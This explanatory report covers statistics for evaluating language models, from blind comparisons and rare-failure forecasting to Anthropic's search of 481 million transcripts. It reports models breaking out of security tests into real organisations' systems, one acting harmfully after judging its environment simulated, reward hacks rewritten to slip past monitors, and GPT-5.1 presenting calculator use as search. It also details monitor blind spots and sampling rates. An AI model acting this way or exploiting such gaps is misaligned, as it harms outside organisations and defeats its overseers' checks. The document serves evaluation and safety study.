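### Blind side-by-side reading

Testers who know which version is new may find what they expect. In a blind side-by-side comparison, the reader sees two unlabeled answers to the same prompt, one from each version, in random order, and picks the better one. The random order also cancels out any habit of preferring the first answer. If the versions are equally good, each should win about half the time.

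Reading 20 pairs takes one person 80 minutes. A split of 15 to 5 or wider would happen by chance only 4% of the time. If readers prefer the old version's answers 80% of the time, 20 pairs have an 80% chance of producing a split that wide in its favor. For the shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the table, readers would prefer the old version only about 54% of the time, and the chance of such a split falls to about 5%. A few readers can establish that a model has become much worse, but they can't rule out a small drop.

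Detecting the 54% preference takes about 1,240 pairs, more than the 785 needed with ratings, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how much better one is. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have met the same limit. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) cites earlier work which found that detecting small differences between translation systems would cost more than anyone could afford.

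Removing the labels doesn't always hide the version. A reader comparing Claude Code's final responses before and after the length limits could often have guessed the version from the length. Blinding also doesn't stop a reader who enjoys flattery from choosing the flattering answer, so for a change like GPT-4o's, the inspector should ask a more specific question than which answer is better, such as which one gives the user more accurate advice.

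### "No drop found" and "no drop larger than two points"

When a comparison finds no significant drop, the versions may be equally good or the sample may have been too small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a way to distinguish these cases. Before the test, the inspector chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable drop. Afterwards, the inspector calculates the 95% confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) and claims that the new version is no worse only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

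Suppose both versions attempt the same 500 tasks, 10% of the results differ between them, and the total scores are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in score runs from −2.8 to +2.8 points, which rules out a drop of three points but not one of two. With 100 tasks, the interval would be ±6.2 points. The lower end of the interval marks the largest drop consistent with the results, just as the rule of three gives the highest failure rate consistent with a sample without failures.

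The paired formula also gives the sample size for such a claim, with the margin in place of δ. If the versions are equally good and 10% of results change, about 870 pairs give an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point drop. Ruling out a two-point drop takes 1,960 pairs, and ruling out a one-point drop takes 7,850. Published claims often use fewer pairs than they need. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines two versions of a model, compressed to run more cheaply, that scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems. Showing that they differed by no more than two points would have taken 2,730 problems.

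The margin should depend on how large a drop would matter in use. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows a loss of three points on 542 programming tasks, and notes that this is less than the gain of at least 5.2 points from moving up to a larger model. For Claude Code, a three-point margin would have been too wide if the drop that led Anthropic to withdraw the length limits was three points.

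In July 2026 Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", but does not give the smallest loss those evaluations could have detected. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of the Claude Code team said they "don't have complete confidence" in the effects of prompt changes. The team has been turning users' complaints into new tests, including one for the model's tendency to stop after two parts of a five-part task and ask whether to continue.

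Small losses can also add up over a series of changes. With 870 pairs and 10% of results changing, the inspector has only a 15% chance of detecting a one-point drop. Five such drops in a row would all go undetected 44% of the time, leaving the model five points worse. If the inspector also compared the newest version with the one from before all five changes, they would almost certainly detect the loss with the same number of pairs.

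## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test set

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that developers test a model on thousands of prompts, while users may send it billions every day. Suppose a company reads 3,000 outputs before release and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If users send a billion prompts a day, that rate would produce a million failures daily. To rule out more than one failure a day, the company would need to read about three billion outputs without finding a failure.

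Testing on a much larger scale narrows this gap but doesn't close it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes removing the old model's reply from past ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations in its study of the method, and doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

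### Each prompt has its own chance of failing

Sampling one output per prompt is the best plan for detection alone, but it records only whether that output failed. A prompt that fails one time in 100 and a prompt that fails one time in a billion will usually both show no failure.

Testing a model once on each prompt can miss failures that appear when the prompt is repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated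 Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with similar scores after a few answers per prompt could have quite different failure rates after many.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a prompt's chance of producing a given behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability is useful even when no test output shows the behaviour. If the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 among 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 prompts, it seems reasonable to ask how high it will be among 100,000.

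### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

Suppose the cooking assistant occasionally answers in rhyme, and its developer has 999 test prompts. The developer first estimates p, the chance of a rhyming answer, for each prompt, and converts it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score ψ rises with p. The formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts any score back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can't exceed 100%.

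Now let S(ψ) be the share of all possible prompts that score above ψ. The i-th highest of M test scores gives an estimate of i/(M + 1) for this share. With 999 prompts, the highest score therefore marks the top 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100. The developer fits a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n prompts, the developer looks for the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

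ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

(The paper prints b with the opposite sign in this last step, apparently by mistake.)

In the invented example, the highest chance among the 999 prompts is 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000. The eight between them lie exactly on the line, though real data would not fit it exactly. The fit gives a = −8.0 and b = −22.4.

| Share of prompts at or above this level | Chance of a rhyming answer | Score | Source |
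|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 178 | −1.64 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 49 | −1.36 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | −1.07 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.29 to the score. If the developer had read one answer to each of the ten worst test prompts, the chance of seeing a rhyme would have been only 0.3%.

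The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in samples. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ sets its location and β its spread. High up in the tail, the term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny. So ln S(ψ) is close to −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. Jones and colleagues don't prove that language models' scores follow this pattern. They expect it partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls in a similarly regular way as computing power grows. The case for the line therefore rests mainly on how well it forecasts.

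A forecast for the worst prompt is not the chance that users will see a failure. If each of n prompts gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. It can be high when no single prompt is especially bad. If 100,000 prompts each have a chance of 1 in 100,000, at least one will fail 63% of the time. The researchers forecast this risk too, by drawing random probabilities from the test results and the extended line.

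### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts that tried to get the answer out of another model. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, which is the version before training as an assistant. They used a set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of getting the answer with any single prompt in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the true highest probability.

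When they forecast the risk for 90,000 prompts from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The 100,000 prompts for each question allow only one such split, so this figure probably comes from at most 76 forecasts (19 questions for each of four models). Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten.

The method, which draws a line through the top ten scores, underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time. A log-normal fit, which draws a normal curve through all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. The shape of that curve depends largely on the ordinary prompts in the middle, which provide little information about the extremes.

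The share of forecasts within a factor of ten measures the size of the errors but not their direction. The share of underestimates counts every forecast below the true value, however small the error, so a forecast of 1.9% counts if the truth is 2%. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time. The straight line does so 34% of the time, so it leans towards overestimating. That is the safer error, since an underestimate may persuade a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

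The average error for the worst prompt was 1.67 powers of ten, a factor of about 47, compared with 2.37 powers of ten for the log-normal fit. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of 2,500. A developer with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

Estimating p can take so many answers that it limits what the tests can show. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one rhyme from a prompt that produces one in 10,000 times on average, the developer in the example would need about 30,000 answers. Testing all 999 prompts this way would take about 30 million. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one fixed sentence that gave the dangerous information and calculating the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This can be calculated from the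 model's token probabilities in a single pass. But the result leaves out all the other ways of giving the same information, just as the probability of one particular couplet would understate how often the cooking assistant rhymes.

They also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 real answers per prompt and searching them for a keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by 0.17 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. This is encouraging, but a failure that shows up in 500 answers is not very rare, and developers most need forecasts of rarer failures, which are harder to make.

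In a further test, the researchers varied the system prompt given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

### Where the line can mislead

Ten points are few, and the highest strongly influences the forecast. If the worst test prompt in the rhyming example had a chance of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 2.1% to 4.9%. A different random set of 999 prompts could easily produce such a change. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts, which seems necessary before anyone bases a release decision on them.

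The tail may also not be straight. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which uses the same line to forecast AI agents' failures, lists several common distributions for which the assumption fails, including the normal distribution and any distribution with a fixed maximum. It also warns that a forecast may be far too low when one kind of task appears in deployment but is too rare to appear in the test.

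Suppose the assistant nearly always rhymes when asked about Christmas pudding, and one prompt in 5,000 is about Christmas pudding. A test of 999 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of these prompts. The line then describes only the other prompts, and forecasts a 2.1% chance of a rhyme for the worst of 100,000 prompts. But about 20 of those 100,000 would produce a rhyme almost every time. Sampling more answers to the same 999 prompts wouldn't help, and neither would estimating each prompt's chance of a rhyme more precisely.

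Small differences in wording can matter almost as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in ways not meant to trick the model under test. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test therefore needs many wordings of each request, in roughly the proportions in which users would write them.

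### Sampling where failures are likely

Besides extrapolation, another way to reduce the number of outputs needed is to test the prompts most likely to fail, then correct for having chosen them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to measure failure rates of models that almost always succeed. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000.

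Measuring such a rate takes far more outputs than finding a single failure. The standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for small p the required number of outputs is

n ≈ p / SE².

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million requires 0.00001 / 0.000001², or 10 million, outputs. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 167 years of full-time work. Reading about 300,000 outputs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

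Kim and colleagues used a program to change the names and numbers in school maths problems, producing about 100,000 versions of each problem. They found that failures clustered on particular values. One problem was to find how many of a juggler's balls were blue golf balls. In about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on this problem, the fraction of golf balls that were blue was 2/7. In one of these, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another problem, a ratio of sugar to water included exactly one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

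A sample with many 2/7 problems would contain many failures, but would overstate the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each failure a weight. If P(z) is the normal probability of drawing problem z, and Q(z) is its probability in the altered sample, the estimate is

estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum of P(z)/Q(z) over all failures.

If the evaluator draws a problem ten times as often as normal, each draw counts one-tenth as much, so the estimate is right on average. This works only if the evaluator can still draw every problem the model might fail.

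As an invented example, suppose 2/7 appears in 1% of problems, and the model fails on 8% of those and 0.02% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.0998%. An evaluator draws 10,000 problems and makes half of them contain 2/7. Failures with 2/7 then get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and other failures get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. On average the sample contains 400 failures with 2/7 and one without, so the estimate is

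(400 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 10,000 = 0.0998%.

This is as precise as plain sampling with about 24,000 problems. The saving is modest because a fifth of all failures occur without 2/7, and the sample contains so few of these that chance has a large effect on the estimate. Even the best split, with 2/7 in about one problem in six, needs only 3.5 times fewer problems than plain sampling. If every failure involved 2/7 and the overall rate were 0.1%, sampling only problems with 2/7 would need about 110 times fewer.

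In practice, the evaluator doesn't know in advance which values cause failures, so Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find them. They start by drawing all values equally often, then in each later round they draw more often the values that appeared in the previous round's failures. After ten rounds, they mix some of the original distribution back in so that a failure outside the suspected values can't receive an enormous weight.

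The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The number of problems needed for a confidence interval of the same width fell by up to a factor of 156, though in some cases it did not fall at all. The next largest saving for any combination of model and problem was 17-fold. The 156-fold saving also depended on how they defined a failure. The model answered each problem several times, and they counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong, which filters out occasional slips and leaves the systematic errors. With 16 votes the saving was 156-fold, but with four votes on the same problem it was about 1.1-fold. A user who asks once gets an unfiltered answer, so the smaller savings are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

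Most of the failure rates the researchers measured precisely were between about 0.01% and 0.1%, at least ten times higher than a rate of 1 in 100,000. The method also needs some failures in the first round, because without them the second round draws problems exactly as the first did. For combinations with no failures in a million problems, the researchers could report only an upper limit of 0.00053%.

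### Rare outputs from a single prompt

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They alter a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 answers, they could estimate chances of a harmful answer of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually don't have for the leading commercial models.

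This could remove the need for a fixed sentence in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, because it estimates the chance of any answer that a judge would call harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own estimates in the same way. Angell and colleagues tried it with 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, so the test was much easier than forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

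Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find rare events in stages, without the model's weights. To find prompts that produce extremely long answers, for example, an evaluator could keep the tenth of prompts with the longest answers, search similar prompts for the tenth with the longest answers, and repeat that search once. Three steps of 1 in 10 lead to an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Their method needed as few as 200 outputs, but it works only for behaviour that varies by degree. It would not find answers that suddenly break off, because the answers to similar prompts show no sign of the problem.

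### A behaviour somebody has to name

All these methods need a program that can decide whether an output shows the behaviour, because no person could read so many. This is easier for maths problems, where the right answer is known. For most other behaviour, another language model has to judge the outputs, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 good outputs. Among a million outputs it flags about 110, of which ten are real failures, so the measured rate is 11 times too high. A person can correct this by reading the 110 flagged outputs, which takes under four hours. Failures that the judge misses are harder to correct for, because nobody reads the outputs it passes.

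The test prompts also have to resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, and note that attackers may change their prompts as they learn what works. Kim and colleagues measure the failure rate over problems generated from a template, which may not match the problems people ask. Eshra and colleagues build prompts from random numbers and caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. OpenAI's replayed conversations come closer to real prompts. In its tests on 20 known kinds of bad behaviour, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of those later observed, though one prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

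Neither the extended line nor importance sampling would find a failure nobody has thought of. Before GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI could have estimated each prompt's chance of producing the word "goblin" and forecast the highest chance among a million prompts, but it had no reason to choose that word. Kim and colleagues' method can discover an unexpected cause, such as the fraction 2/7, but the evaluator must first define the failure, in this case a wrong answer.

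An automated audit searches the new replies in OpenAI's replayed conversations for kinds of failure that aren't on the list. In a retrospective test, the audit found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. That was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. The basic formula still applies, because the audit can only detect a fault that occurs in the sample.

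## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

When the outputs already exist, their number is fixed and a program can search all of them for a rare failure. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic set out to check whether any Claude model had broken into a real computer system during a security test. It searched about 481 million transcripts, the stored records of what models wrote and did, and found seven test runs in which this had happened.

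### The narrow search and the wide one

Developers measure how well a model can attack computers by hiding a piece of text on a practice machine and asking the model to break in and retrieve it. The model should not be able to reach the internet. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests.

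Anthropic published the first results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents, made up of six runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open.

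Anthropic used an AI agent for this search so it could disclose the incidents quickly, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, a single January run by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of 481 million transcripts, which included many tests unrelated to security and records from reinforcement learning. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The search found the same four incidents, which now comprised seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

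Without a search, the incidents might have stayed unknown. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed them. The office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that it saw nothing to suggest the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

### What random reading would have cost

The basic formula assumes that the inspector returns each transcript to the pile after reading it, so the same one could be drawn again. Setting each transcript aside after reading it, called sampling without replacement, saves a good deal of reading here because the sample is a large part of the pile.

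Let N be the number of transcripts, K the number that contain the failure, and n the number the inspector reads. The inspector misses the failure only if all K transcripts lie in the unread part of the pile. The first lies there with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the second lies there with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for K factors. When K is small compared with the unread part, each factor is close to 1 − n/N, so

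chance of a miss ≈ (1 − n/N)^K.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)).

With six runs among 141,006, the inspector must read 39.3% of the transcripts, or about 55,400, rather than the 70,400 given by the basic formula. With seven runs among 481 million, the share is 34.8%, or about 167 million rather than 206 million.

Reading 55,400 transcripts at two minutes each would take one person 11 months, and reading 167 million would take nearly 2,800 years. Two minutes is far too little for these transcripts, because each of the seven runs represented 10 to 34 hours of work by the model, and some had more than 1,500 steps.

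Anthropic had to find all K runs, not just one, because it had to notify everyone affected. The chance of finding them all is about (n/N)^K, which stays low until the inspector has read nearly everything.

| Transcripts with the failure | Share to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Share to read for a 95% chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 39% | 99.1% |
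| 7 | 35% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 99.9% |

An inspector who read 55,400 of the first 141,006 transcripts would have had a 13% chance of finding all three incidents. In practice, an inspector who finds one incident knows what to look for and can switch to a directed search.

Filtering the transcripts first saves far more reading than sampling without replacement does. Anthropic looked only at runs that could have reached the internet, which raised the failure rate from about one in 69 million to one in 23,500 and so cuts the random reading needed about 3,000-fold. However, this filter also excluded the fourth incident.

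### Model readers and their false alarms

Another language model can read the outputs, but it will sometimes flag a good one. Suppose the failure rate is 0.01%, and the model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. A million outputs contain 100 failures, of which the model catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good outputs. Somebody must then check 10,089 flagged outputs, or about 112 for each real failure found.

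In general, if f is the share of good outputs that the reader wrongly flags, and s is its recognition rate,

flags per failure found = 1 + f(1 − p)/(sp).

When failures are rare, f affects the number of flags per failure caught much more than s does. A reader that caught every failure would still produce 101 flags for each one. If it caught 90% of failures but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good outputs, it would produce 12 flags for each failure caught.

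Anthropic ran the three incidents from July through the filters that stop users of its released models from carrying out cyberattacks. The filters would have blocked all three, but they reacted to the instructions at the start of each transcript, which asked for an attack. They would presumably react to most security tests, whether or not the attack succeeded or caused harm. A reader that flags every transcript has a recognition rate of 100% but doesn't reduce the number of transcripts left to check.

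Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, which kept those environments in training longer.

### Dividing the work between two stages

A second reader can check the first reader's flags before a person sees them. Suppose it also catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, and its errors are unrelated to the first reader's. It then flags 81 of the 90 failures it receives and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. The table shows the results for the same million outputs, assuming a person takes two minutes to read each output that reaches them.

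| Method | Failures found, out of 100 | Outputs a person must read |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect human reader, no model | 100 | 1,000,000 (33,000 hours) |
| One model reader | 90 | 10,089 (336 hours) |
| Two stages | 81 | 181 (6 hours) |
| Three stages | 73 | 74 (2.5 hours) |

Each stage reduces false alarms a hundredfold, but the misses compound because each later stage checks only what the previous one flagged. The recognition rate of the whole chain is the product of the separate rates, here 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The third stage is not worth adding because it saves three and a half hours but loses eight failures.

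Anthropic's wide scan divided the work in the same way. The first pass only had to catch nearly everything while using little compute, so it could look for something as crude as a web address. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Many were presumably harmless, since plenty of ordinary tasks involve web addresses. Someone reading the flagged transcripts at random would still have needed 3.2 million reads, or 53 years, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven runs. The second pass therefore also needed a model, and it had to be strict, because wrongly escalating 1% of the flagged transcripts would have left people with 92,000 to check.

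Anthropic also uses two stages to monitor Claude's everyday work inside the company. The second stage includes hierarchical summarization, in which, as Anthropic describes it, a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the second stage reduces false positives about 185-fold, but it also discarded most of the true positives in two of the cases Anthropic tested. People then read about 50 records a week.

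Losing half of the real failures can be worthwhile when people have time to read only 50 outputs a week. With the first reader from the table and no second stage, 50 random flags would contain a real failure about every other week. A second stage that cut false alarms 185-fold and kept half of the real failures would leave 45 real failures and 54 false alarms per million outputs, so 50 reads would find about 23 real failures. Mowshowitz notes that the losses must be more or less random. If the second stage always discards one kind of failure, nobody will ever read an example of it.

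### Testing monitors on known failures

To estimate s in the calculations above, a company can run a monitor on transcripts that it already knows contain failures. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its recognition rate runs from about 82% to 95%. This estimate applies only to failures like those in the test.

Anthropic's figure of about 90% for its training monitors comes from a test of this kind. The figure is the share of reward hack types that the monitors reliably detected, not the share of individual episodes, so they wouldn't necessarily catch nine in ten examples of each type. The test also included several datasets known to make models misbehave more widely, and the monitors reliably detected all of those.

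Each of the missed kinds looks like ordinary work. In some, the model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check. In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The monitors misclassified an attempt to misuse a tool as inefficiency. They let another kind pass because the instructions in that episode described the trick as permissible. Anthropic sometimes writes such instructions on purpose to keep a model from learning that it is misbehaving.

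Anthropic then made the test harder by asking Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite hacks that the monitors had reliably caught. After one attempt at each, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second version unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against these monitors, so a model in training wouldn't get such feedback.

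Anthropic already knew of four incidents when it ran the wide scan, which made the scan a small test of this kind. The scan found all four, but one that catches only 47% of incidents would do so one time in 20, so the result is compatible with missing about half. Counting the seven runs instead raises this lower limit from 47% to 65%, but four of those runs attacked the same target in the same test, and a scan would probably find or miss them together. Anthropic could have learned more by adding a few dozen varied, invented incidents to the transcripts. Finding all of 59 such incidents would have raised the lower limit to 95%.

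### Transcripts outside the search

The first search's 141,006 transcripts did not include the January incident, so even reading all of them could not have found it. If a search covers a share c of the places where a failure might be, and the failure is equally likely to be in any of them, the chance of finding it is at most c.

Anthropic's regular monitoring had a similar gap. The company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, and it has said that its work missed tests run by outside companies the most. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, lists the sampling rates for use inside the company. The rates are 100% for some common coding tools, 0.2% for other traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% for everything else. The blogger places the cyber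 incidents in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

At a fixed sampling rate, the chance of reading at least one affected transcript depends on how many times the failure has happened. A monitor that reads 0.2% of transcripts reaches a 95% chance after about 1,500 failures, and one that reads 0.02% reaches it after about 15,000. If the failure has happened in only seven runs, a monitor that reads 0.2% has a 1.4% chance of including at least one of them.

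The chance of detection is higher if the monitor samples individual steps instead of whole transcripts. In a run with 1,000 harmful steps, a 0.2% sample has an 86% chance of including at least one. The monitor must also recognise the step as harmful, so the chance of a flag depends on the sampling rate multiplied by the recognition rate. If the monitor recognises half of such steps, the chance of a flag is 63%. If it recognises 1%, the chance is 2%.

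Some AI activity is never logged, so it can't be sampled. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

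A monitor that isn't running raises no flags, which can look like a clean result. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers used models without the usual filters against biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, so an absence of flags would have been no evidence about the some 133 million exchanges in that period. Anthropic later used a model to read the transcripts it had kept and found no concerning misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company nevertheless concluded that other gaps of this sort were now more likely.

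Mowshowitz argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review, even where danger seems impossible. At the sampling rates above, this would find only failures that happen thousands of times. But it would give unexpected failures some chance of being seen, and it would keep a model from learning that certain contexts are never inspected.

### Misses shared by every pass

A model reader with a 90% chance of catching each failure catches 99% of them in two independent passes over all the transcripts, but a second pass finds nothing new if the reader always catches nine kinds of failure and never the tenth. Both readers would have a 90% recognition rate on a test with equal numbers of each kind, and only running them again would distinguish them.

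Anthropic found this kind of blind spot when it tested newer monitors on the three July incidents. They included the offline monitor it used internally, which reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the filter in Claude Code's auto mode, which judges each action before it runs. The table shows how much of each run these monitors would have flagged or blocked.

| Model involved | Offline monitor | Auto-mode filter |
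|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 1% of actions, so probably missed | 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% of actions |
| Internal research model | caught, because the model wrote about the harm | 7% of actions |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems around it were simulated, and the offline monitor classified its actions as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from 1% to about 50%. A 1% rate is of little use even in a long run, because the monitor may mistakenly flag as many actions in harmless runs.

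This complicates the case for reading a model's reasoning, which helped OpenAI's monitor catch cheating on coding tasks and also helped with the internal research model. The offline monitor flagged none of that model's actions, and would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor is therefore not enough alone, either with or without the reasoning. Running it both ways and accepting a flag from either run would have caught all three incidents, but with up to twice as many false alarms.

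The auto-mode filter did worst on the internal research model, possibly because that run looked most like a normal exercise. It did well on the run that the offline monitor missed. Using two monitors that miss different failures is more useful than running the better one twice. A company can find such pairs by testing monitors on the same known failures.

Claude also did the second pass of the wide scan, so the scan could have shared the offline monitor's weakness. The scan did find the Mythos 5 incident, which suggests that its instructions avoided the problem in at least that case. A log of network connections would be a more independent check, because it records which machines a model contacted regardless of what the model wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly.

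### A common behaviour in a rare situation

Anthropic found the behaviour in only seven of 481 million runs, but it was far more common in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built after the incidents. The exercise had the same flaw, in that the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and Anthropic ran it 150 times with each of several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, so two runs have a 97% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. The rates for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%, so a 95% chance requires nine and eight runs respectively.

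These rates probably overstate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, since an automated auditor was trying to provoke it, and the models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that something in the environment was fake. Even so, the situation seems to have been much rarer than the behaviour was once a model was in it. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Testing one would have taken far less reading than any search of ordinary transcripts, but somebody had to think of it. Checking the connection would have been easier still, since a single request to an outside address from each test environment shows whether it can reach the internet. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify this before every evaluation.

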